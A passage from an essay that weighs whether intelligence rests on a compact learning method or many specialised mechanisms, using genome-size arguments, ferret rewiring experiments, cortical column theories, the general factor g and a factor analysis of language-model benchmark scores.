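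Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in nearly all the gaps in the genomes of six ape species, including the chimpanzee. Across all the apes they compared, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of one genome could not be matched one-to-one with another's. Chimpanzees are among humans' closest relatives, so the low end is the natural one to try. That is about 390 million of the chimpanzee genome's 3.14 billion letters, and single-letter changes bring the total to about 430 million. At two bits a letter, with half the total assigned to the brain, Nielsen's estimate rises from 125 million bits to 430 million, and the ratio of the wiring to that estimate falls from half a billion to about 160 million. The top of the range would lower it to about 80 million.

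The genetic difference is more than three times as large as Nielsen thought, but this hardly affects the argument. Two bits per letter is also a crude estimate of the information in DNA. Part of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, which contains much less information than its length suggests. In the gorilla, Yoo and colleagues found 3.8 million letters that consist of one unit of about 36 letters, repeated over and over. If the copies were perfect, 72 bits would describe the unit and about 17 more would give the number of copies.

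Single-letter changes, however, take more than two bits each to specify, because turning chimpanzee DNA into human DNA also requires knowing where each change goes. For 35 million changes spread over 3 billion positions, that takes about eight bits per change, plus one or two more to pick the new letter, or some 330 million bits altogether. Most of these changes probably have no effect on the brain. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten or so, which is enough when the gap is a factor of millions.

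### Rules instead of wiring

People who hold the compact-theory view infer that genes can supply only rules for growing a brain and for learning, not the wiring itself. A rule can be much shorter than a full description of the wiring it produces. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", a rule given by Shuvaev and colleagues, specifies a grid of any size. Nielsen concludes that the genome must contain only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, and that people ought to be able to understand them one day.

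Kurzweil thinks the rules are shorter still, because the genome is repetitive. In a 2007 talk, he said that one sequence, Alu, recurs 300,000 times, and he estimated the compressed genome at 50 to 100 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. His earlier Edge essay, *One Half an Argument*, gives a figure of only 23 million bytes.

He arrived at such figures in two ways. First, he took the uncompressed genome, which he rounds to 800 million bytes, assumed that software could compress it by 90 per cent, and allowed for some further savings. Second, he counted up from the genes. About 26,000 genes with 3,000 useful letters each make 78 million letters, or about 20 million bytes. He reduced this to about 12 million bytes because different three-letter DNA "words" often have the same meaning, then doubled it to cover the DNA that controls when genes are active.

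The 90 per cent saving looks much too high. The best programs for compressing DNA shrink a human genome by only about a fifth, because old copies of a repeated sequence have each picked up different mutations. And the doubling is a guess. But Kurzweil's figure may be reasonable even though his method was bad. Comparisons among mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the human genome, or 75 million of its 750 million bytes, while the rest can change without much harm.

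To explain how a small genome could produce a complex brain, Kurzweil compared the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, an image that shows new detail however far one zooms in. The formula is about six characters long, but the image can fill billions of bytes. His biological example was the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps with skills such as catching a ball. It contains more than half the brain's neurons, but Kurzweil said its design takes only tens of thousands of bytes because it repeats a module with four types of neuron ten billion times, with some random variation.

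The Mandelbrot image, like the digits of pi, can be described by a short formula. But a genome doesn't determine every connection in a brain the way that formula determines every point in the image. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA but different brains. If an adult brain contains more information than the genome, the extra information came from somewhere else, and Kurzweil's critics focused on its source.

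### What a genome needs in order to work

In August 2010, press reports of another Kurzweil talk put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes. About half of that, 25 million bytes or a million lines of code, was for the brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design is not in the genome at all. He described the genome as the data and development as the program. DNA supplies a set of molecular tools, with some conditional logic about when to use them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings.

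One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a small protein that is active in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would shrink its description to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does only through experiments on how it affects other proteins, and nobody could have worked it out from the sequence. Myers added that nobody could even predict what shape a protein would fold into. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since learned to do that for most proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is still far from enough to determine its role in a growing embryo.

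Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding DNA. He had used the genome only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010) also rejected this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that measuring the information in a seed doesn't tell you the limit on the complexity of the process it starts, just as counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

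The processor analogy works because people write the games separately and install them later. It fails for a process that gets no further input from outside, because the result's description length can't be much greater than that of the initial input and the procedure combined. So Kurzweil is right that the genome limits something, but other things also feed into a brain, as Myers rightly says, and the question is how much they add.

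Chance and experience also shape the brain. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on a neurology blog, argues that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. To develop properly, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation, the motor system needs practice against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. The post also objects that Kurzweil's repeated modules are not simply repeated, since each has its own connections to the rest of the brain and to the body.

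These objections are strong against the claim that a brain is simple, but much weaker against the claim that a short program could produce one, because a learning program also needs data and usually random numbers. Nearly every child gets light, gravity and conversation, and engineers can give a machine something similar. The compact-theory view requires only the inherited part to be small, not the finished brain.

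The cell that reads the DNA is harder to account for. A few hundred letters of DNA can specify a protein because chemistry does the folding, so the DNA doesn't have to describe it. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues more generally that genetic "encoding" is a metaphor. A gene reliably yields its protein only when its surroundings are normal. A stand-alone program for growing a brain would therefore have to describe those surroundings too.

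The additions might be fairly short if computing time were unlimited. The laws of physics behind chemistry are compact, and DNA encodes the proteins that make up much of the machinery that reads it. The starting state of an egg cell would add an amount that nobody has measured. But no computer could follow every molecule in an embryo for nine months. A practical program would have to replace the chemistry with shortcuts, and nobody knows what they are or how long they would be. Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code is therefore not an estimate for a program that anyone could run.

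A short program can also be hard to find. There are more possible thousand-bit programs than atoms in the observable universe, and a million lines of code is 200 million bits at Kurzweil's rate of 200 bits per line. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much remained to be learned about the brain, and the size of the genome doesn't provide one.

### Room for a thousand mechanisms

If Kurzweil's figures are right, 25 million bytes is small compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring, but large compared with what is needed to describe a single mechanism. If the cerebellum takes 25,000 bytes, 25 million could specify a thousand different organs, each as intricate as the cerebellum, or a thousand separate programs of a thousand lines each. Cosmides and Tooby's collection of mini-computers would fit easily, including the knowledge built into each one.

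One general learning rule would also fit in the genome, with nearly all the space left over for fine-tuning. Nielsen mentions this possibility and would be glad if it were true. The genome is too small to specify trillions of brain parts separately, but few people on the many-parts side believe it does. Its size doesn't help us decide between one mechanism and a thousand.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

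Zador starts from the same mismatch between genome and wiring, which he calls the "genomic bottleneck", but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that animals are born with highly structured brains, and that most of their behaviour comes from this structure rather than from clever learning. The genome has to contain that structure in compressed form.

Part of Zador's case is that children learn from far fewer labelled examples than image systems do. Researchers trained one such system on more than ten million. A child who asked for a label every three seconds, day and night, would need a year to collect as many. Zador allows that children might have a powerful way of learning without labels, and language models have since learned a great deal from mostly unlabelled text, so this part of the argument is not decisive.

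Animal behavior is better evidence. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. No learning method can explain a skill that an animal has before it has any experience to learn from. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Zador also gives a reason why evolution would favour innate abilities. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first will survive to breed. Learning is an advantage when the world changes too fast for genetic change to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Innate abilities and learning often work together. A young rat, for example,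 forms a mental map the first time it explores open ground, so it must be born with the ability to make maps, even though it learns each map from experience.

Humans learn for longer than perhaps any other animal, as Zador acknowledges, so spiders and colts may be a poor guide to what makes people intelligent. But they do show that genes can contain compressed instructions for particular skills, even though genes can't list the brain's wiring. The compact-theory argument therefore can't rely on that limit alone to show that genes contain only a general method of learning.

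Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, tested whether this kind of compression is possible in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by adjustable connections. They gave each unit a binary label, a little like the molecular tags on a real neuron. A small "genome" network took the labels of any two units and returned the strength of the connection between them, so it could fill in all the wiring of a much larger network. The researchers alternated between training the large network on its task and adjusting the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They then tested how well the large network performed as built by the small one, before any further training.

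The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 636,000 parameters, and the small networks that built it, its "genome", had fewer than 2,000 in total, a compression of 322 times. Before any training, the large network got 94 per cent of digits right, compared with 98 per cent after full training and 10 per cent by guessing. With a genome of 613 parameters, it got 79 per cent right. On a harder test with colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network compressed 92 times got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent after full training. A network for playing the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500 times.

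The small networks mostly passed on knowledge specific to one task. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The networks built for photographs performed better at first but then learned no faster than usual. Their early layers, which pick out simple visual features, did pass on some general structure that helped with reading house numbers. In a simulation of a running cheetah, networks that passed through the bottleneck ran normally from the start, while ordinary training often produced animals that tumbled along on their heads. For this task, however, the researchers reported only about fivefold compression.

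These experiments show that a small set of rules can contain a skill, as Zador's argument requires. But by the group's own counts, the human cortex requires compression by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and nobody has shown that the method can achieve this on a hard task. The researchers also fed what each large network had learned straight back into its "genome". Parents can't write what they have learned into their children's DNA, so evolution has to reach the same result through selection, which is slower.

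Zador's reading also implies that part of the genome is more like a compressed set of trained parameters than a learning program. Natural selection has acted on brains for hundreds of millions of years, and the genome encodes some of the results, such as a mouse's defensive reaction to a looming shape overhead. An engineer who wrote only the learning program would have to use data to supply what those parameters provide.

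The genome's 6 billion bits therefore limit the combined size of the human learning program and the knowledge people are born with, assuming a living cell reads the genome. They don't limit what an adult knows. The two sides disagree about how much of the total is learning program and how much is inborn knowledge, which can't be determined by counting the genome's letters. The division depends on how the brain works, particularly on whether the cortex uses one method of learning for everything or many.

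## One learning method or many in the brain

If the cortex learns everything by one method, the part that normally handles hearing should be able to learn to see. Neuroscientists at MIT led by Mriganka Sur tested this in ferrets, whose brains are so immature at birth that a surgeon can change where the nerve fibres from the eyes grow. Their best-known results appeared in two papers in *Nature* in April 2000.

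### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station with a separate part for each sense. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes an experiment that rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex in six ferrets. The day after the ferrets were born, the researchers cut off the auditory thalamus from its normal inputs and destroyed a part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eyes usually end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers had left its connections to the auditory cortex intact, so as the ferrets grew up, that cortex received visual signals along its usual input line.

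When the ferrets were adults, the researchers looked for an orientation map. In a normal visual cortex, a neuron responds best to edges at one particular tilt, and neurons that prefer the same tilt lie together in patches. At certain points, patches for all the different tilts meet like the blades of a toy pinwheel. (Nielsen, who cites the ferrets in Neural Networks and Deep Learning as limited evidence for a simple theory, describes the patches as detecting where a light is coming from, which is a mistake.)

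The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the test patterns. In the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex had an orientation map, and its neurons were as selective for tilt as those in a normal visual cortex. Its internal wiring had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot showed up in about 12 separate patches of connected cells, as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex. But the map was cruder than that of a normal visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and its patches were larger and less evenly spaced.

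Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use such signals. They rewired only one side of the brain, then taught the animals to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. During training, the lights appeared where the ferrets could see them with the normal side of the brain. When lights later appeared where the ferrets could see them only with the rewired side, they still went to the spout for light. According to *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), later destroying the ordinary visual pathway through the thalamus made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex ruined the response to light but not to sound.

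The ferrets' vision was poor, however. They could tell wide stripes from narrower ones, but could not make out stripes as fine as a normal ferret can. The Pallas Lab later found that the rewiring also made the cortex worse at handling sound.

The auditory cortex learned to use signals from the eyes, which suggests that each area of the cortex does not have its own built-in way of learning. But its map was not as good as the visual cortex's, which suggests that the areas are not fully interchangeable either. Sur took a similar view in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, saying that the environment has an enormous effect but does not "write on a blank slate".

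Makin and Krakauer think that many scientists have read too much into the ferret experiment. The main behavioural test was detecting a light, which doesn't require an orientation map, so it didn't show that the animals used theirs. Visual and auditory cortex also have much the same circuit to begin with. In both, signals arrive in the fourth layer of cells, neurons that excite one another amplify the signals, and other neurons dampen their neighbours' activity. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and has a different layout.

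This is a good argument against the idea that the cortex can become anything, which Makin and Krakauer dispute, but a weaker one against a common learning method. Seeing and hearing are very different jobs, and the compact-theory view would predict a shared circuit for both. However, the evidence for a shared circuit covers only the areas where sensory signals first arrive.

Injuries in newborn humans allow a broader test. If any healthy piece of cortex could learn any job, a baby who had a stroke should usually recover well, but Makin and Krakauer report that most such children have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, because after damage to the left side of the brain it can rely on the matching areas on the right, but those areas already contribute to language in healthy people. Spare cortex evidently doesn't learn whatever job is needed. However, a large stroke also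 destroys long-distance wiring, and no learning method can learn a task if the relevant signals never arrive.

### Mountcastle's column

The idea of a common circuit is older than the ferret experiments. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that neurons in a narrow column through the thickness of the cortex respond to the same kind of input. In 1978 he proposed that these columns work similarly throughout the cortex. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his view that the motor cortex has "nothing intrinsically motor" about it, nor is the sensory cortex inherently sensory. On this view, an area is visual or auditory mostly because of what it connects to.

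Mountcastle wrote only that the columns have a similar "processing function". Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of hand-held computers who turned to brain research, later described this as a common algorithm, which is a stronger claim. Mountcastle restated his view in *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997). He allowed that columns in different large regions may differ in their cell types, connections and even mode of processing, and he claimed a basic similarity only within a region.

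A common algorithm also needs a specification, and *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposes one. Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that keep track of where an animal is. Each cell fires at many places, which form a lattice across the floor, so a single cell can't identify the animal's location. Groups of cells with different lattices can identify it together. If one group can distinguish 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten groups can distinguish 20^10, or about ten trillion.

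Hawkins and colleagues propose that every column of the cortex contains cells like those that track an animal's position in a room, except that these track positions on objects, such as where a fingertip is on a cup. As the finger moves, the column stores what it feels at each position, and so learns the shape of the whole cup from one small patch of skin. Many columns do this at once, for both touch and sight. To represent a logo printed on the cup, a column needs only the logo, the cup and the position of one relative to the other. Hawkins's group thinks people handle abstract subjects like mathematics in the same way, as arrangements of things in a kind of space.

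Experimenters have found signs of grid-like cells in the human frontal cortex and in the part of a rat's cortex that deals with touch. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers far from every column. The group has also built a working system, Monty, named after Mountcastle. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested it on recognising household objects and judging their orientation. Monty consists of learning modules modelled on cortical columns. Each senses only a small patch of an object at a time, moves its sensor to learn more, and can vote with the others on what the object is. Monty could handle objects in new positions after little training, and could learn new objects without overwriting old ones.

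So one kind of module, copied many times, can learn shapes. But Leadholm and colleagues say Monty is at a "nascent stage", and a module that recognises mugs is weak evidence about how people learn grammar. An earlier paper from Hawkins's group, *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World*, acknowledged that Mountcastle's hypothesis was still controversial, partly because people found it hard to imagine a single function that could do everything the cortex does.

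### Reasons to expect many mechanisms

The psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues Marblestone and Dean suspected that people could not name the single function because there isn't one. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), they noted that nearly four decades of research had produced no agreement on whether the cortex has a standard circuit. They suggested that it might instead use a varied set of elementary operations, somewhat like the basic instructions of a computer chip. For example, one operation might hold an item in memory, and another might choose between competing signals.

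In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, the summary of a talk, Marcus suggests that the cortex is an array of blocks, each able to perform several operations depending on how it is set. Evolution could have produced this variety by duplicating a block and altering the copies. An area's function would depend on how its blocks are set as well as on its inputs and outputs.

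This proposal is compatible with the ferret experiments, because visual signals might have switched the auditory blocks to a setting they already had. It also allows a fairly short description of the cortex if the set of operations is small. Like the lack of a theory of intelligence, the long failure to agree on a circuit is weaker evidence than it seems, because neuroscientists can't yet tell what most circuits compute. One of the supporting arguments also looks weaker now. The *Frequently Asked Questions* that accompany the 2014 article say there is little evidence that a uniform architecture can account for language and abstract thinking, but language models consist largely of many copies of one kind of layer.

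An older argument starts from what all people have in common. Nielsen reports that evolutionary psychologists have found complex behaviours in every culture, including music, dance, pronouns, swear words and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Many behaviours are controlled by particular brain areas, which lie in similar places in everyone. Minsky, in a reply to reviewers of *The Society of Mind*, pointed to the brain's "hundreds of different regions and nuclei", many with clearly different designs.

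Reading shows why a fixed location in the brain doesn't prove that evolution built a specialised mechanism. Nearly every literate adult has a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, whatever the script. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so evolution could not have built a specialised mechanism for reading. The area probably develops in the same place in different people because that part of the cortex receives detailed visual signals and is well connected to the language areas. The same learning method, with the same wiring and similar experience, will produce the same specialised regions in different people.

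Universal behaviours can also have common causes outside the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, which can be explained without a gene for it. Pronouns may be universal because people everywhere need a quick way to refer to one another. The incest taboo is harder to explain this way. Children who grow up together usually feel little attraction to each other as adults, even when they aren't related. This looks more like an inborn rule about whom to desire than a conclusion each child draws from experience.

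Counting the kinds of cell in the brain shows more directly how varied its parts are. In 2023 a team from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and the Allen Institute in Seattle published an atlas of the adult human brain. The team grouped more than three million cells, taken from about a hundred places, by which genes were active, and found 461 broad groups and more than 3,000 finer ones. We would hardly expect a brain that needed only one circuit to have so many kinds of cell.

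But much of the diversity is in the midbrain and hindbrain, evolutionarily old regions that control things like breathing, reflexes and arousal. Different areas of the cortex mostly share the same main kinds of cell in different proportions, although the primary visual cortex has some distinctive ones. If the simplest many-parts view were right, and each kind of thinking had its own machinery in the cortex, the cortex should have had the most variety. The cell counts don't rule out this view, because neurons of the same types might form very different circuits, just as engineers can make a radio or a calculator from the same kinds of transistor.

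### A uniform learner with many built-in signals

Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 article, has since taken a position between the two camps, drawn largely from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem starts with more or less random connections and adjusts them through experience, like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

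According to the outline of Shapira's interview with him, *The Man Who Might Solve AI Alignment*, Byrnes became interested in neuroscience through Hawkins. His idea of a learning subsystem draws heavily on Hawkins's idea of a uniform cortex. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the cerebellum, and by his estimate makes up about 96 per cent of the human brain's volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, where cells are especially varied. That variety makes sense if the subsystem consists of hundreds of small circuits for separate purposes, such as hunger, pain, disgust and interest in faces.

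The scheme has to explain how genes could reward anything abstract. A gene can't refer to the idea of a spider, because no one can say in advance which neurons in a child's cortex will come to represent spiders. Marblestone discusses this problem in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), drawing on Byrnes's work. The steering subsystem needs only a crude detector, perhaps for something small that scuttles over the skin, and a reflex to flinch. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch from everything else the brain knows. It soon responds to the word "spider", or to a friend's warning about one on your back, though the genes contain no information about words.

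Marblestone argues that AI researchers have more to learn from the brain's rewards than from its architecture. In machine learning, a reward or target is often a single line of code, such as "predict the next word". Evolution may have produced a great many rewards and targets, each adapted to a stage of life or a part of the brain, so that a child learns the right things in a useful order from little experience.

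If that is correct, both sides are partly right. The brain's learning method could be short, as the compact-theory view says, while the complete inborn design includes a long list of specific signals. These signals would explain much of what Cosmides and Tooby attribute to crib sheets. For example, newborns who turn towards face-like patterns will see a lot of faces, and a general learner can learn the rest from them. Zador's colts and spiders, which have skills from birth, would depend on the hardwired part.

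It's unclear how much of the list AGI would need. A machine has no use for hunger, and its developers can choose its training data, so it doesn't need an instinct that directs its attention to faces. It might still need something like curiosity. In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes said AGI would very likely be "brain-like", but didn't argue for it there. Nobody has a complete list of the brain's steering signals, and Byrnes's main research project is to work out how human social instincts operate. Until someone completes the list, we can't tell from this scheme how long a full description of the inborn part of intelligence would be.

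### Bigger brains and separate lineages

Salamon and colleagues count the link between brain size and intelligence as evidence against the idea that intelligence is a list of unrelated tricks. This evidence doesn't depend on understanding the brain's circuits. One of the studies they cite found that, among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better than brain size relative to body size, which suggests that extra brain tissue is useful for more than managing a bigger body.

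Among humans, brain size correlates only weakly with test scores. Studies using brain scans have mostly found correlations between 0.2 and 0.3, so size accounts for roughly 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Comparisons between species also have exceptions. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and ravens match apes on some tests of planning with brains that weigh around 15 grams. Counting neurons in the cortex, or in the corresponding part of a bird's brain, explains some of these exceptions, because elephants have most of their neurons in the cerebellum and birds' neurons are very tightly packed.

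Many specialised circuits could grow together, so the two views differ more over abilities that evolution never selected for. Enlarging a circuit for judging distances should improve that skill, but it's not obvious why it should help with algebra. Yet people can learn algebra with a cortex of about 16 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect from enlarging an ordinary primate brain to human size. This favours a general method that improves with scale. But people owe much of this ability to schools and a long mathematical tradition, and humans 50,000 years ago had brains as large as ours but no algebra.

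The other evolutionary argument is that animals capable of complex learning are only distantly related. Salamon and colleagues list octopuses, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a flatworm and lived more than 500 million years ago. If complex learning required one long list of particular mechanisms, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to produce them all several times. A method with only a few ingredients would be much more likely to evolve more than once.

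However, the lineages might have assembled different lists. An octopus that opens a jar and a crow that bends a wire into a hook both look clever to an experimenter, but their brains may have little in common. The lineages also shared a flatworm-like ancestor that already had neurons, and probably connections that changed with experience. Salamon and colleagues mention some preliminary evidence that evolving a nervous system took an unlikely coincidence, which might not happen on most planets with life. We can't judge from the later successes how unlikely it was, because all of these animals inherited a nervous system. Only one lineage developed science, so the repeated successes are evidence about complex learning and not about the full range of human abilities.

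People's uneven abilities complicate the picture further. Humans easily recognise a friend across a street but struggle to multiply two long numbers in their heads. Salamon and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Steven Pinker, suggest that people handle unfamiliar tasks with abilities that evolved for something else, such as when they use mental pictures to think about abstract quantities. They infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than a general thinking skill, and that many different combinations of specific abilities can approximate general intelligence.

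That would explain why such different animals became good learners without requiring them to share one method. This version of the many-parts view is hopeful for engineers, because they would not have to reproduce the particular parts that humans have. It also affects what the studies of brain size measured, because they rely on each person or animal having an overall level of ability, and a mind made of borrowed and specialised parts might not have one.

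## Whether mental abilities rise and fall together

Statistically, people have something like an overall level of ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern with nearly every kind of mental test, from vocabulary to rotating shapes in the head. A single number for each person, called the general factor or g, captures much of this pattern. According to David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores. Sets of tests that psychologists devised independently give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95.

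Whether we can conclude that one mechanism lies behind all these abilities depends on what g is. A small calculation makes this clearer.

### One factor from three tests

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that either score perfectly predicts the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it is no guide at all. The results are:

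- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.56
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.48
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.42

Spearman proposed that each score has two parts, one that comes from g and one specific to the test. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their correlations with g. The only positive correlations with g that fit are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles (vocabulary and arithmetic, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so g accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in vocabulary, 49 per cent in arithmetic and 36 per cent in puzzles. The average is about 50 per cent, although nobody measured g directly.

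People often mistake a correlation for the share of variation it predicts, which is the correlation squared. The LessWrong article *general intelligence* reports that Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between marks in French and English, and wrongly concludes that one predicts 67 per cent of the variation in the other. The correct figure is 0.67 squared, or about 45 per cent.

Three tests can't show that Spearman was right, because almost any three positive correlations can be split up in this way. Ten tests produce 45 correlations, so if ten numbers can reproduce them all, that is real evidence for his theory. In practice, g alone doesn't quite reproduce them, because similar tests correlate more strongly than g predicts. The standard model, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, therefore puts g at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow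 abilities at the bottom.

### What else could produce g

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited g in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow all the others. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) lists the "strong common IQ factor" first among Yudkowsky's six reasons for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. People with a talent for algebra also tend to have larger vocabularies, which suggests that mental abilities may share a mechanism. Anyone who discovered how to improve that mechanism would improve all of those abilities at once.

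In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky calls g "pretty weak evidence, but it exists", and adds that researchers who believe in g have made better predictions than those who believe in multiple intelligences.

Hanson replied with three other explanations but cited no evidence for them. The first was assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. If articulate people often marry people who are good with numbers, perhaps because universities bring them together, children who inherit one talent will more often inherit the other, even if the two depend on different genes and parts of the brain. Hanson also suggested that the brain's chemistry might set the level of some resource that every circuit needs, much as a weak battery can slow every program on a laptop.

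His remaining suggestion was that abilities support one another. Psychologists have developed this idea into the mutualism model. Suppose a child's arithmetic ends up at some natural level plus a quarter of the child's vocabulary, because a good reader gets more out of a maths lesson. Suppose vocabulary likewise ends up at its own natural level plus a quarter of the arithmetic. If the natural levels vary equally and are unrelated, the final abilities will still correlate at 0.47. A set of such abilities would yield a general factor even though nothing in the child's head corresponded to it.

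In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling model, in which test scores correlate because the tests use some of the same abilities. If there are a thousand small, unrelated abilities and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 abilities each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. One factor will account for about half the variation, as it does in real data. The model is an extreme form of the many-parts view, and it produces g as well as a single mechanism does.

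So g is evidence against a mind made of isolated tricks that neither overlap nor affect one another, but it isn't enough to determine which of the remaining explanations is right. People with good memories tend to do well on other mental tests too, but a medical case shows that correlated abilities can depend on separate machinery. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could afterwards form almost no new lasting memories of events, but the surgery spared most of his other abilities, and he still scored above average on an IQ test.

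A deeper problem with using g as evidence about how intelligence works is that g measures differences between people, and anything everyone has equally can't contribute to those differences. If all humans had exactly the same learning method, it would add nothing to g, even though it might be the most important fact about human intelligence. *general intelligence* argues by analogy that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not whether a "Fly-Q" predicts which pigeons fly fastest. The article treats g as minor evidence and gives more weight to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which concerns what the whole species can do.

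### The general factor in language models

AI models offer a useful comparison with humans, because people know far more about how the models came to differ. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, analysed language models as though they were people taking an IQ test. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI, though more than half of the scores were missing. The models were released between February 2019 and December 2025, and range from GPT-2 to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

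Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. This was partly because later models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed that trend by comparing each model's scores with those predicted from its release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent.

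That is still well above the human range, but the methods differ a little. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. With few tests, this gives higher figures than Spearman's method. It would give 66 per cent instead of 50 in the example with three tests.

He then looked at separate periods, using the five benchmarks where possible and otherwise four, without postgraduate science.

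| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | too few models |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained bigger networks on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Their designs then diverged, as some companies divided their networks into specialised parts that switch on only when needed, some trained especially for programming, and some let models reason at length before answering or use tools such as code interpreters. The benchmarks' weights in the general factor also shifted, which he attributes to models using tools for routine work. But the largest shift, of 6.4 degrees, came when he added a single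 model, DeepSeek V3, so it is weak evidence of a change across the whole field.

The decline is uncertain. Krakauer says four models are too few to test the last figure. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent is based on seven models in each period, and such small groups produce large factors by chance. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relationship, the first factor still reached about 58 per cent one time in twenty. A running analysis did find a statistically significant turning point in early 2024, but he warns that each step reuses nearly all the data from the step before.

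The correlations may also have fallen because the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods. As models approach full marks, their scores differ less, and accidents such as badly worded questions account for more of the remaining differences. This can lower correlations even if no model has become more specialised.

When Krakauer also subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with postgraduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, but models that were strong on one pair tended to be weak on the other. He interprets this as specialisation hidden by apparent generality, and compares the models to Minsky's society of mind.

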